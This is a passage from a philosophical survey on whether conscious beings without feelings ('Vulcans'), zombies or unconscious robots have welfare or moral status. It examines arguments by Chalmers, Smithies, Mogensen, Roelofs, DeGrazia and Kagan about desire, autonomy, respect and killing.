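3. Vulcans have no disposition to feel pleasure.
4. Therefore Vulcans are not welfare subjects.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. In Smithies's example, someone who takes a long walk in hot sunshine only to buy beer has an instrumental desire to walk and an intrinsic desire to drink the beer. Smithies assumes that only welfare subjects have moral status, so he infers that Vulcans have no moral status.

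The conclusion follows from the premises, so Chalmers has to reject at least one of them. He rejects both general principles. He is somewhat inclined to deny that welfare depends on attitudes, because he thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude towards it. He is much more confident that reasons for action do not have to come from feeling.

### Radioman

The main evidence that goals without feeling carry the verdict comes from Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought this state might explain why Radioman turns on a particular radio but could not make the act sensible.

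In Smithies's more detailed version of the case, Radioman's behaviour is not a reflex, since he will not press a button that he believes is connected to explosives. Turning on radios gives him no pleasure, leaving them off causes him no displeasure, and he does not enjoy imagining them on. Turning on a radio has no downside for him, so no competing reason could be outweighing a reason to do it, yet he still seems to have no reason to do it.

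Radioman is a problem for the motivational theory, which implies that he wants radios to be on because he is disposed to turn them on. The desire would have to be intrinsic, since turning on radios isn't a means to anything else he wants. Smithies holds that every intrinsic desire gives its owner some reason to act. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, so he doesn't desire to, and a disposition to act is therefore not enough for desire.

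Smithies's answer is that Radioman lacks pleasure. People who want something for its own sake are disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it, for no further reason. He argues that this pleasure gives them some reason to bring it about. The reason need not be selfish, since parents who take pleasure in the thought of their children doing well can act purely for the children's sake.

But Radioman lacks both pleasure and any belief that turning on radios is worthwhile, so the case has a confound of its own. Restoring one feature at a time gives a better test. If he loves the click of the switch but has no opinion about its value, turning on radios seems sensible, if eccentric. If he feels nothing but knows that a flood is coming and that the radio will warn everyone in the building, turning it on also seems sensible.

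Quinn thought Radioman needed the belief, and Smithies thinks he needs the pleasure. Mogensen thinks either would be enough, which fits both versions of the case. Chalmers is inclined to say that even the original Radioman wants to turn on radios and has at least some reason to, though not an especially good one. But he adds that Vulcans are not much like Radioman, since they act on judgments that science, their families or their careers are important.

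Smithies anticipates the suggestion that the Vulcan's motives count because they are much more complex than Radioman's. He answers that no amount of complexity would give Radioman a reason if he still took no pleasure in the thought of turning on radios. He seems right that complexity alone does not help. A man who turns on radios in an intricate mathematical sequence for no reason is as puzzling as one who turns them on at random. The flood warning changes the case because it gives Radioman something worth achieving.

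### Whether a judgment of value can justify an action

Smithies denies that evaluative beliefs, such as the belief that a goal is important, can do this. He first argues that they are not necessary, because children and animals can act reasonably without making judgments about value. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn reasonably helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn Jim in.

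Smithies argues that evaluative beliefs are not sufficient to justify action. If Radioman believes for no particular reason that there is value in turning on radios, the belief is unjustified and cannot justify what he does. If he has good grounds for the belief, it only passes on justification from those grounds. The grounds need justification in turn, and the regress has to stop somewhere. Smithies thinks pleasure can stop it, because someone can be pleased about a thing for no further reason.

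Chalmers points out that a similar argument would apply to mathematics. If beliefs can only pass on justification they get from elsewhere, mathematical beliefs also need support from something other than belief, and few people think that this support has to be a feeling. Philosophers commonly stop this regress by proposing that some beliefs are justified without resting on others, that intuitions support some beliefs, or that beliefs support one another by fitting together. Chalmers sees no reason why beliefs about value could not be justified in the same ways.

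Mogensen finds the argument strange coming from Smithies, who has written elsewhere that believing something is defeasible evidence for its truth. If so, even the bare belief that a goal matters would have some support. Mogensen also replies, independently of this point, that one can require evaluative beliefs to be justified before they can make an action reasonable. Smithies would then have to show that only feelings can justify them, and Mogensen finds no argument for that. Other philosophers have proposed perception, intuition and testimony as sources of such justification.

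These replies refute the claim that a Vulcan never acts reasonably. A Vulcan doctor who believes, on good evidence, that an operation will save a child has an excellent reason to operate, even if the belief only transmits a reason that originates elsewhere.

It is less clear that the doctor's goals make the doctor a welfare subject. Smithies allows that morality might give people reasons that do not depend on their desires. He could therefore say that the doctor's reason comes from the child's welfare and is no evidence that the doctor has any welfare. His principle about welfare requires attitudes that are themselves a source of reasons, as pleasure is supposed to be.

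Intuitions about value may meet this demand. Smithies thinks pleasure provides reasons because it presents something as good without relying on a further belief. If finishing a proof could simply seem worthwhile to a Vulcan, with no feeling attached, that experience would present finishing it as good in the same way, so Smithies's dilemma about justified and unjustified beliefs would not apply. He would need a separate argument that nothing can seem good to a being that feels nothing.

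### Having something at stake

DeGrazia makes the objection to affectless goals without a theory of reasons, using the example of angels who do what is right without feeling anything about it. Shepherd quotes his explanation of why someone might still grant them moral status, which is that having aims seems to give them an interest in others not interfering. DeGrazia rejects this because he thinks beings who don't care emotionally about their aims have nothing at stake. He even questions whether "values" and "aims" are the right words. He assumes that having interests is both necessary and sufficient for moral status, so if the angels have none, they lack moral status.

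Chalmers's distinction between Vulcans and Radioman does not answer this. The angels act on what they judge important and have excellent reasons for what they do, yet DeGrazia thinks nothing is at stake for them.

An argument by Heathwood, which Mogensen summarises, supports the same conclusion. People sometimes do things only because they think they morally ought to, with no positive feeling about them. Intuitively, they are acting against their own interests. But if satisfying any motive made a person better off, doing their duty would benefit them to that extent. The natural explanation is that satisfying a desire is good for someone only if what they desire attracts them.

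Mogensen himself accepts that a being without affect has no welfare. He reads the Resonance Constraint as the idea that what is good for people cannot leave them cold, and everything leaves a being without affect cold. He tests this on an example from Dale Dorsey, who thinks valuing something need not involve feeling. Stan, a lawyer, judges that moving to a small town near his family would be good for him, but he is too burnt out to feel anything about it. Dorsey says Stan values small-town life all the same.

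Mogensen suspects that burn-out is hiding a positive feeling that Stan is still disposed to have. He therefore imagines a Stan who is full of energy in the city, sincerely believes that a small town would be best for him, and becomes glum and listless whenever he visits one. This Stan seems wrong about what is good for him. But the example adds bad feelings as well as removing good ones. A Vulcan would not become glum in the small town, so the example does not show that the Vulcan's judgment would be mistaken.

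Shepherd reports a different reading of the constraint, on which something resonates with a being if the being has a positive attitude towards it. A Vulcan's judgment that its research is good might then be enough for the research to resonate with it. On that reading, the constraint no longer counts against the view that Vulcans have welfare, and may even support it.

The angels are also an unusually favourable case for DeGrazia because all their aims concern doing what is right. If an angel tries to save a drowning child and fails, the obvious loser is the child. Chalmers's Vulcans, however, may have personal projects and act from self-interest. Suppose someone burns the only manuscript of a book that a Vulcan has spent ten years writing. No one other than the Vulcan is an obvious loser. Carruthers's account of harm implies that the Vulcan has suffered a setback once it finds out, while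 DeGrazia's implies that it has not, however long it worked. The judgment that nothing is at stake seems less secure here than it does for the angels.

Stipulating that the Vulcan judges the loss to be bad for itself doesn't settle whether the loss is bad for it. Smithies answers that the judgment would be false because Vulcans have no welfare, but someone who already thinks that projects pursued without feeling can make a life go better will call it true.

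Killing the Vulcan may be wrong even if it has nothing at stake. On Mogensen's view, its autonomy is enough to make killing it wrong. Self-government, rather than the satisfaction of desires, would then explain the verdict.

### Motivational sentientism

Even if affectless motives matter, Smithies argues, Chalmers cannot appeal to the Vulcan's desires without giving up part of his original view that consciousness is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. If the Vulcan has moral status because it is disposed to pursue goals, then consciousness is not necessary, since zombies have such dispositions too. If it has moral status because it makes conscious judgments about value, then consciousness is still necessary but not sufficient, since many conscious beings are too simple to make such judgments.

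In a later paper, Chalmers accepts some of this. He is willing to consider limiting moral status to beings with affective, cognitive or agentive consciousness, which would exclude a creature that only senses light. He also suggests why a zombie's desires, if it has any, might not count. His proposal, which he calls speculative, is that things are genuinely meaningful only to conscious beings, so only they can gain something of value by getting what they want. A finished research project may have value beyond the experience of finishing it, but without experience the project would mean nothing to the researcher.

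Luke Roelofs, responding to Chalmers's Vulcans, gives consciousness a more specific role. On Roelofs's motivational sentientism, moral status depends on conscious states that present their subject with reasons to act. Pain qualifies, because it makes relief seem called for. A conscious judgment that a goal is worthwhile may also qualify, even if it involves no feeling. The argument for the view has four steps:

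1. If conscious states motivate a being's actions, the being acts voluntarily, for reasons that those states provide.
2. It therefore has reasons to act, at least as things appear from its own perspective.
3. Moral agents can empathise with the being and take on its reasons as their own reasons for helping it.
4. Therefore the being matters morally for its own sake.

This argument concerns what is enough for moral status. The claim that nothing else is enough also needs support. According to Smithies, Roelofs supports it by arguing that only consciousness can rationally motivate action. A zombie's inner states may cause it to run from a fire, but nothing seems dangerous to it, so it has no perspective from which an outsider could adopt its reasons.

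Roelofs uses "motivation" to mean that some prospect seems attractive, or some action seems called for, from the subject's point of view. A mere cause of behaviour is not enough. So one can agree with Quinn about Radioman without excluding Vulcans. Finishing an experiment seems called for to a Vulcan scientist, but nothing about radios seems attractive or called for to Radioman.

It also means that a creature in pain can matter even if it can't do anything about the pain, since the pain still presents a reason. So if conscious judgments without feeling can motivate, the view has the same implications as the rule that a being matters if it has either feeling or both consciousness and agency.

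Roelofs leaves open whether such judgments can motivate, and is not certain that Vulcans are possible. Shepherd reports that some theories connect consciousness and motivation in a way that would rule out Vulcans, and that Roelofs finds these theories "neither obviously correct nor obviously false". The view therefore supports only the conditional verdict that Vulcans matter if they are possible and their conscious judgments give them reasons.

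A being's reasons to pursue its aims may not give other people reasons to help it. People can imagine sharing the aims of a stamp collector, a miser or a man planning revenge, which makes the aims intelligible but doesn't show that anyone should help. Roelofs can answer that the being still counts morally even if helping it would be wrong for other reasons, such as harm to the victim of the revenge. DeGrazia would object that an aim the angel doesn't care about gives others no reason to help for the angel's sake, as opposed to the sake of the people it is trying to help.

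Empathy may also lead people to attribute feelings to a being described as having none. Carruthers observes that people who enter into another creature's frustrations always imagine states with a subjective feel, which may reflect how imagination works more than what matters morally. He was warning against denying sympathy to creatures that have no such states, but the same tendency can make people too generous. Someone who takes on a Vulcan's reasons for finishing its book will probably feel some disappointment at losing the manuscript, and may then attribute that disappointment to the Vulcan.

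Roelofs says the Vulcan case has force because we see Vulcans "as agents like me", which fits this theory well. If Roelofs is right, the verdict depends mainly on recognising a fellow agent, and little on the Vulcan's capacity to see colours or hear music. Consciousness then matters because it makes the Vulcan's goals into reasons from the Vulcan's own point of view. Chalmers objects that a being with rich thoughts and no motivation would still matter. Shepherd asks why an unconscious agent should not matter too.

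A different kind of Vulcan could help to separate these explanations. Suppose it consciously sees its laboratory and hears its colleagues, but all its goals and judgments of importance are unconscious. It does excellent research but never experiences the work as worth doing. For Carruthers, it can still be harmed when it learns that the research has failed, because what matters is the thwarted desire. Chalmers would apparently also say that it matters morally, if non-affective desires in any conscious creature are enough. On Roelofs's view it would not matter morally, because no conscious state presents it with a reason to do anything. The original Vulcan case doesn't distinguish between these views, because that Vulcan consciously judges its goals to be important.

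## Rational self-government as the source of the verdict

Mogensen agrees with Smithies that nothing can be good or bad for a Vulcan, yet he thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill one. A Vulcan works out for itself what is worth doing and lives accordingly. For Mogensen, the killing is wrong because it overrides this self-government, not because of anything the Vulcan loses. Many philosophers think that the capacity for self-government, or autonomy, is what makes someone a person. If Mogensen is right, people who condemn the killing are responding to the Vulcan as a person, so their verdict is little evidence about conscious beings that are not persons.

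### Humanity and respect

Mogensen starts from a distinction that Warren Quinn, the inventor of Radioman, drew in 1984. The morality of humanity, in the sense of humaneness, gives people reasons to promote the welfare of others, including animals. The morality of respect gives them reasons not to override a rational agent's decisions about her own life, even foolish ones. If a woman wants to spend her savings on a boat she will hardly ever use, concern for her welfare is a reason to stop her, but respect is a reason to let her buy it.

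Adult humans usually fall under both moralities. Many animals, such as rabbits, plausibly fall only under the morality of humanity, because they can suffer but do not direct their lives by reflection. Mogensen asks whether some beings could fall only under the morality of respect, because they govern themselves but nothing can benefit or harm them.

The idea that reason has a dignity of its own is much older than Quinn. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, trace it to Kant, who thought rational autonomy gives humans and all other rational beings their dignity. On one reading, Kant based all moral obligations on respect for autonomy. Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that some obligations have this basis.

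### Artemis

Mogensen describes an agent called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot, to find out whether autonomy requires feeling. He stipulates that she meets conditions that philosophers have proposed for autonomy.

Artemis can step back from her impulses and decide whether to act on them. Philosophers influenced by Harry Frankfurt explain this ability through second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A dieter who craves chocolate cake may also want to lose the craving, and she distances herself from it by siding with that second desire. Mogensen adds that Artemis makes judgments about what is worth doing. Second-order desires don't require such judgments, since someone could want to lose a craving without thinking it bad.

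Her judgments are also reasonably good. They are mostly consistent and accurate, and she acts differently when her reasons change. A man who calmly concluded that only the number of bricks in Belgium mattered would fail this condition, however carefully he reasoned.

She also knows enough about the world to apply her judgments. She can find out what her options are and what is likely to follow from each.

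Finally, Mogensen stipulates that Artemis's values did not come from manipulation. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of tiny robots that enter someone's brain and rewire it, leaving him with values alien to him. The person may reflect on those values and pursue them sensibly, but many philosophers would deny that he is governing himself. Mogensen admits that philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, since parents also shape their children's values.

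None of these conditions refers to feelings. Mogensen needs only one possible agent with autonomy and no affect, so it is enough for him that the conditions together guarantee autonomy and that an agent could meet them all without feeling anything. He doesn't claim that they are necessary, and he allows that someone who follows a passion against her better judgment might be autonomous too.

Non-cognitivists deny that value judgments describe the world as ordinary beliefs do. If these judgments were feelings instead, Artemis could not make any. But non-cognitivists need not equate value judgments with feelings. Allan Gibbard, for example, holds that to think an act rational is to accept a norm that permits it. Accepting a norm means, roughly, tending to follow it and being disposed to avow it sincerely in discussion, and Artemis can do both without feeling.

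Other philosophers think that emotions are value judgments. Grief, for example, might be the judgment that one has lost someone irreplaceable. This view may seem to imply that Artemis has emotions. Mogensen answers that even these philosophers count only some value judgments as emotions. Martha Nussbaum requires a judgment about the importance of things beyond one's control, and Robert Solomon described emotional judgments as hasty and dogmatic. Artemis could judge a colleague's death to be terrible without judging it in that way.

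### Whether anything is good for Artemis

Mogensen next argues that a being without affect is not a welfare subject. He surveys the main theories of what makes a life go well and finds that most support this conclusion.

| What is good for someone | Why a being without affect misses out |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Pleasure is a kind of affect |
| Enjoyment, valued by more than how pleasant it feels | Enjoyment is a kind of affect |
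| Happiness | Happiness has an emotional component |
| Getting what one desires | The desires that count involve feeling |
| Getting what one values | Valuing involves emotional dispositions |
| A list of goods such as loving relationships, virtue and achievement | Many of the goods involve feeling |

Achievement is the least obvious example. Mogensen reasons that it requires effort, which plausibly requires a capacity for bad feelings. But a Vulcan that spends ten years writing a book has surely made an effort in some sense, even if the work never felt like a strain.

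The agreement between these theories is also less impressive than it looks in the table. The theories about desires and values exclude Artemis only if desiring and valuing involve feeling, which Chalmers disputes. Mogensen defends the emotional reading with Heathwood's argument about duty and the Resonance Constraint, so his case depends more on those arguments than on how many theories agree.

Several theories conflict with his conclusion. One is Dorsey's, on which people can value something by judgment alone. Delon, in *Agential value*, denies that welfare requires sentience, and infers that some animals and machines could have moral status without being sentient. Perfectionists, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, think that living well consists in developing the capacities central to one's nature, which even a plant can do. Other philosophers hold that knowledge or autonomy is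 good for people whatever they feel about it.

Mogensen responds to some of these theories by adding details to Artemis. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka tie the important capacities to being alive, and Artemis may be a robot. She may also lack knowledge, because she never fully believes anything and is at most, say, 95 per cent confident. Some philosophers who call autonomy good for people mean independence of mind, and Artemis may have decided on reflection to defer to others about how to live. Mogensen concedes that he can't always find a detail of this kind.

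At most, these details show that some possible autonomous agent has no welfare. They do not fit the Vulcan in Chalmers's story, which is presumably alive, knows a lot of science and makes its own decisions. In the interview, Mogensen himself says that if knowledge is good for its possessor, Vulcans could plausibly have that good. Killing one might then be wrong partly because of what it would have gone on to learn. Smithies objects that knowing random trivia doesn't benefit people unless it satisfies their curiosity or some other desire. But his objection is less obviously right about important truths, such as the ultimate fate of the universe, which are often what people mean when they count knowledge as a good.

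### Wronging someone without harming them

Mogensen's first argument that people could wrong Artemis even if she has no welfare begins with paternalism, which is roughly interfering with someone for her own good. In the interview, he imagines that someone with a talent for finance hacks into his accounts and secretly reinvests his money. Mogensen ends up richer, but most people would still think that the hacker acted wrongly. The same seems true if he ends up exactly as well off as before. A natural explanation is that the hacker took control of money that was Mogensen's to manage. If this reason against interfering doesn't depend on his welfare, it should apply to Artemis too.

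Mogensen considers an objection based on Jonathan Pugh's claim that autonomous choices rest partly on beliefs about the good life. According to the objection, respecting people's autonomy may just mean letting them pursue what they think is good for them. An autonomous agent would then have to believe that things can be good for her. Since autonomous agents are well informed, this belief would probably be true, which would make her a welfare subject.

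Mogensen answers with the case of the vegan housemate. It is wrong to slip undetectable amounts of meat into her stew, whether she avoids meat for her health or for moral reasons. It is also wrong if the cook isn't thinking of her welfare and only wants her to have enough protein to look after her sick mother. So respect for people extends to their moral convictions as well as their plans for a good life, even when they expect their convictions to make them worse off in some way.

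But the housemate has a welfare in every version of the story, so the stew case does not show that a being that cannot be harmed can still be wronged. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Mogensen, asked whether respecting choices might matter only when the chooser can be better or worse off. Autonomy might count only in combination with welfare, as Kagan's criticism of additive reasoning would suggest.

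A better test would put a Vulcan in the housemate's place. Suppose surgeons can give a Vulcan the capacity for joy and know it would be happy afterwards. The Vulcan thinks it over and refuses, because it expects feelings to distract it from its work. The only welfare at stake is what it would gain, which is a reason to operate. If forcing the operation on it still seems wrong, its refusal apparently matters morally even though it has never had any welfare. But people may just be applying a rule they learned from human patients.

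### Killing persons

In his second argument, Mogensen asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of agents like Artemis, without their consent, to give a hamster a huckleberry. If only welfare counted and these agents had none, no welfare would be lost by killing a million of them, and the hamster's small pleasure would justify it. Like Chalmers, Mogensen finds this unacceptable, and he thinks autonomy explains why.

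His explanation comes from Jeff McMahan's work on the ethics of killing humans. Death would take far more from a cheerful woman of 25 than from a depressed man of 80, yet murdering the man seems about as wrong. It also seems seriously wrong to kill someone painlessly against her wishes, even if her life is going so badly that living longer would not increase her lifetime welfare. If the wrongness of killing depended mainly on lost welfare, it should vary as much as the loss does. McMahan holds that the capacity for rational self-determination gives persons a standing that others must respect, however good or bad their lives are.

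The respect-based account therefore predicts Chalmers's judgment that killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human. If a killing is about as wrong when the victim would have had no future welfare, a Vulcan's lack of welfare should also make little difference. Mogensen allows that this pattern may fail in extreme cases, and that a being with no capacity for welfare might be one. Still, the prediction is an advantage. He argues that consciousness alone explains the verdict less well, because a very simple conscious animal seems to matter little or not at all.

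The two explanations also differ about consent. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan that doesn't care whether it lives or dies. Mogensen can agree, since a Vulcan that doesn't care hasn't consented to being killed. But if the Vulcan considered the matter carefully and told the commuter to go ahead, respect for its decisions would no longer be a reason to spare it. Anyone who still thought the killing monstrous would need another explanation, such as the value of conscious life.

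A Vulcan baby is a harder case for Mogensen. It feels nothing and cannot yet reflect on how to live, so neither welfare nor autonomy gives us a reason not to kill it. Human babies also lack autonomy, but they can feel pain. If killing the Vulcan baby seems nearly as bad as killing an adult Vulcan, self-government cannot be the whole explanation. Mogensen could reply that the potential for autonomy also counts, but his argument concerns agents who are already autonomous.

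Respect may explain only part of the reaction to Chalmers's trolley case, because the case is about whom to save, and Mogensen thinks that people's claims to help depend especially on their welfare. Someone who needs money for food or medicine has a claim on others, but someone who wants money to give to a church does not, even if the church matters more to him than eating. So on Mogensen's view people owe Vulcans non-interference, but perhaps not much help. It would be gravely wrong to push a Vulcan into a river, but if it fell in, its request for a rope would be more like the request for church money. Yet most people who share Chalmers's verdict would probably throw the rope as readily as they would to a human.

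### Whether only beings with interests can suffer a wrong

Some philosophers would reject Mogensen's argument because they think only beings with interests have moral status. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum took this position in 2021. In *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), DeGrazia proposes that a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations about how to treat it and have them for its sake. He takes this to mean that the being must have a self-interested standpoint, and restates the condition in terms of interests. A being that feels nothing would then, like DeGrazia's angels, have no interests and no moral status.

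DeGrazia compares beings without consciousness to a car that needs oil and a painting that needs protection from vandals. Neither has a point of view, so nobody could owe it anything for its own sake. The comparison works well for plants, which he is discussing there, but a Vulcan does have a point of view. It would see a vandal approaching its manuscript and judge that he ought to stop. DeGrazia acknowledges in a note that someone might attribute interests to a conscious being that had values but no sentience, though he disagrees.

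His first definition is also easier to accept than his restatement of it. Someone who leaves meat out of the stew does so for the vegan's sake, even if he is certain that eating meat would do her good. Here acting for her sake means deferring to her decision, not serving her interests. If this use of the phrase is proper, people could have obligations for a Vulcan's sake even if it had no interests.

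Smithies accepts that morality may limit how people promote welfare, but he holds that these limits protect only welfare subjects, because everything else matters only through its effects on them. Here he assumes the point that Mogensen disputes. Smithies takes the link between welfare and moral status from *Reality+*, where Chalmers defined a being with moral status as one whose welfare we need to take into account. In his later paper, Chalmers says only that such a being matters in moral decisions for its own sake, which is compatible with Mogensen's view.

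Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take an alternative to interests from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that people are full and equal members of society because they have the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets them understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, and that anyone with both would be a "self-authenticating" source of valid claims, able to make claims on others in her own right without first showing that she would benefit.

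The argument was developed for artificial systems, but a Vulcan that keeps its agreements and has plans for its life would qualify too. But Rawls was asking who counts as an equal citizen, and he wanted an answer that people with very different moral and religious views could share. A defender of the interest view could accept his answer for politics and still deny that it settles who matters morally.

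### The utilitarian reply

Welfarist consequentialists, such as utilitarians, judge acts only by their effects on welfare, so they will not accept respect as a basic duty. They can still explain why people shouldn't hack into each other's accounts. As Mogensen says in the interview, people who interfere with someone for that person's own good often misjudge what is good for them. A general rule against interfering may therefore produce more welfare than deciding case by case.

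This rule has no obvious purpose when the victim is a Vulcan, because there is no welfare to misjudge. The utilitarian would have to say that people learn to respect choices by dealing with humans, then do so out of habit even where it does no good. This could explain the intuition about the huckleberry, and making the case more extreme would not refute the explanation, since habits can persist in extreme cases. But a utilitarian who thinks that Vulcans have no welfare must also accept that killing any number of them for the huckleberry would be right if nobody else were affected. Mogensen assumes that utilitarianism is false, so his argument will persuade mainly those who already think that some duties don't depend on welfare.

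### Self-government without caring

Artemis may be harder to understand than her description suggests. An agent who doesn't mind whether she succeeds can seem to be carrying out instructions rather than running her own life. In humans, feelings help show which goals are really a person's own. If a man says his children come first but is never worried or pleased about them, people will doubt that he means it.

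Chalmers discusses the objection that Vulcans don't care about anything. He grants that caring could be defined to involve feeling, but he regards living by one's judgments of importance as a way of valuing things. On this account, what a Vulcan is prepared to give up shows what it values. If a Vulcan parent abandons its career to nurse a sick child, and changes the treatment when the evidence changes, it is hard to dismiss the parent as merely following procedures.

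Smithies's claim that evaluative beliefs cannot justify actions is a more serious threat. If it were true, Artemis's judgments about what is worth doing could never give her a good reason to act, and it would be hard to see how she could govern herself rationally. Chalmers's and Mogensen's replies therefore matter for her autonomy as well as her welfare. If they succeed, she can act for good reasons, though it may still be true that nothing matters to her in DeGrazia's sense.

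Respecting a being's decisions may not require that it have emotions about them. A doctor needs an adult patient's consent to operate, and a calm refusal counts as much as a tearful one. The strength of the patient's feelings affects how much distress operating against their will would cause, but not whose decision it is.

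## Keeping the agency and removing the consciousness

If agency explains the verdict about Vulcans, people should reach the same verdict about an unconscious being with the same agency. The standard example is the philosophical zombie. Chalmers allows several versions: a physical duplicate of a human, a duplicate only in function or behaviour, or an unconscious system as close to an ordinary human as possible. A zombie pulls its hand off a hot stove, makes plans for the weekend and complains when they fall through, but it has no conscious experience.

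### Zombies on the tracks

Chalmers describes three trolley cases with zombies, setting aside any use the zombies might be to others. When the choice is between one human and one zombie, he judges strongly that we should save the human. With five zombies instead of one, he still thinks we should save the human, but less strongly. When the choice is between a conscious chicken and a planet of humanlike zombies, his intuitions are quite unclear, and he reports that other people's are widely divided.

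The one-to-one case tests whether consciousness counts for anything. The five-to-one case tests whether zombies have full moral status, because if each zombie mattered as much as a human, five zombies would outweigh one human. The chicken case tests whether zombies have any moral status. If each had even a very slight status, a planet of them would outweigh a chicken, so anyone who saves the chicken must think zombies count for practically nothing.

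These cases have their own confound, because humans and chickens have feelings. Someone who thinks that only feeling matters would also save them from the trolley. The Vulcan trolley case helps separate consciousness from feeling. Chalmers would let a human die to save five Vulcans, and would let five zombies die to save a human, so he must rank five Vulcans above five zombies. Feeling can't explain this ranking, because neither group has any, and agency can't easily explain it, because a zombie can have as many goals as a Vulcan. Consciousness therefore seems to matter, but agency may matter too. If lives simply add up, the two verdicts require only that a Vulcan count for more than a fifth of a human and a zombie for less than a fifth. A zombie that counted for a tenth of a human because of its agency would fit both verdicts.

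In practice Chalmers would kill the chicken, even if he were certain that the zombies weren't conscious, because he doesn't rule out that unconscious beings matter. In his view, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. At those odds, a thousand zombies are worth one chicken in expectation, and a planet of eight billion zombies is worth eight million chickens. So we can infer very little from his choice about how much he thinks a zombie matters.

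Uncertainty could also explain some of the reluctance to kill Vulcans. A commuter who thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that a Vulcan matters as much as a human should still not kill one to save an hour. The trolley verdict is harder to explain this way, because someone who saved five Vulcans over one human purely as a precaution would have to think it more than 20 per cent likely that a Vulcan matters as much as a human.

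Chalmers also considers that zombies might matter morally. They arguably have intelligence, rationality and agency, and these may bring at least partial moral status. Some environmental ethicists think that a tree matters to some degree for its own sake, and if it does, then presumably a zombie does too. He even says that it would not be unreasonable to think full moral status is possible without consciousness. His argument about Vulcans does not depend on ruling this out.

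### Kagan's robots

Shelly Kagan goes further in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. He imagines that people discover a planet of robots who make art, have friends and raise families. The best scientific theory of consciousness implies that these robots have no experiences. A scientist from Earth captures a small robot and, despite its protests, is about to cut it open. Its mother begs the scientist to spare her child and angrily insists that nobody has the right to treat it as a mere thing. In the passage that Shepherd quotes, Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong. His reason is that the robots are "full-blown agents", with plans and hopes for their own lives.

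Uriah Kriegel has the opposite reaction. He complains that Kagan's story slips in words for experiences ("desperately", "angry", "emotional") and relies on readers' automatic assumptions about what such behaviour means in conscious beings. Without these, he thinks, only someone seriously confused could believe that rearranging a "collection of metal plates" harms it.

Kriegel is right about the wording, but his own is no more neutral, since a surgeon could likewise describe a patient as a collection of cells. In a fairer version, the larger robot would say in a level voice that it built the smaller one, that the smaller one intends to study geology, and that neither consents to the dissection. This robot would be about as calm as a Vulcan. People who still want to protect the Vulcan but no longer care about the robot are probably responding to consciousness, or to the Vulcan's being alive,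 and not to agency alone.

Other features of the story could also affect the verdict. The victim is a child, and many people would find it hard to ignore a mother's plea whatever they believed about her. Readers also have to trust a theory of consciousness over the evidence of a robot begging for its child's life. Someone who suspects that the theory is wrong has a strong reason not to cut the child open out of curiosity, just as Chalmers has a reason to spare the zombies.

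Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, shares Kagan's verdict but not his explanation. Kagan uses "agent" to mean something with preferences about itself that guide its behaviour, and he understands preferences as dispositions to act. A corporation seems to meet this condition. It pursues aims, and there are good philosophical arguments that these aims belong to the company itself and not just to its employees. Yet breaking up a corporation does not horrify people as dissecting the robot does. Mogensen writes, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." He thinks people care about the robots because the robots have emotions, which corporations lack.

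But corporations differ from robots in many other ways. They have no bodies or faces, they consist of people who will survive the break-up, and the resulting companies may carry on the same business. A lack of sympathy for Samsung is therefore weak evidence that agency doesn't matter, but it does suggest that agency in Kagan's undemanding sense isn't enough. The self-government that Mogensen later attributed to Artemis requires much more, including reflection on what is worth doing.

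### Emotions and desires that nobody feels

Mogensen argues that there is no contradiction in saying that an unconscious robot has emotions, as part of a larger argument that some unconscious beings could be welfare subjects. He starts from Heathwood's view that people benefit from getting what they want only if it genuinely attracts them. He takes this kind of attraction to involve a positive emotion, or at least a disposition to have one. If there can be emotions that nobody experiences, it doesn't follow that such attraction requires consciousness, though most people would infer that it does.

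One of his examples is a driver whose car has gone out of control. She concentrates so hard on not crashing that she doesn't notice her fear until the car stops and she sees how deeply her fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. If people are conscious only of what they attend to, which is controversial, her fear was unconscious.

The experimental evidence comes from Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman. They showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a lemon-lime drink. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but they did affect how much thirsty people poured and drank. The researchers concluded that the faces had caused emotional reactions that people could not detect, even when asked about their feelings.

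Critics reply that the participants may have had conscious feelings too faint or brief to report. Even if the reactions were unconscious, they were very weak, and Mogensen admits it is hard to believe they made anyone's life better or worse. Nobody has produced intense unconscious fear in a laboratory, so he turns to Kagan's robots as the best available test of whether strong unconscious emotions would matter. He gives the test limited weight because people associate emotion so closely with feeling that they may be unable to imagine a terrified robot that feels nothing.

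A serious limitation of Kagan's case is that readers may imagine that the mother feels her desperation, putting back the consciousness that the story leaves out, much as readers who picture a disappointed Vulcan put back the affect. The case may then show only that people care about suffering.

Unconscious emotion also complicates the Vulcan case, because few readers will have thought about whether the Vulcans they imagine have it. Chalmers stipulates that Vulcans have no good or bad experiences, which does not strictly exclude unconscious emotions. A Vulcan scientist might work harder after a success and slow down after a failure because of an inner state that resembles joy or dejection in everything except how it feels. Mogensen says that such a Vulcan could have desires of the kind that matter for welfare. He says a Vulcan without such states could not, but thinks it might still deserve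 respect.

### From acquaintance to knowledge

Shepherd doubts that comparing reactions to robots can settle whether unconscious agents matter, since very able philosophers react in opposite ways. He asks instead what could explain why Vulcans matter, and whether that explanation would also apply to zombies.

He first looks for an explanation that gives consciousness an essential role. The rich variety of Vulcans' experiences doesn't help much, because if a neutral experience of brightness has no value, it is unclear why adding neutral sounds, textures and thoughts should produce a valuable collection. He thinks the best candidate is acquaintance, or direct awareness of something. For example, people are acquainted with their own headaches but know about other people's headaches only from what those people say and do.

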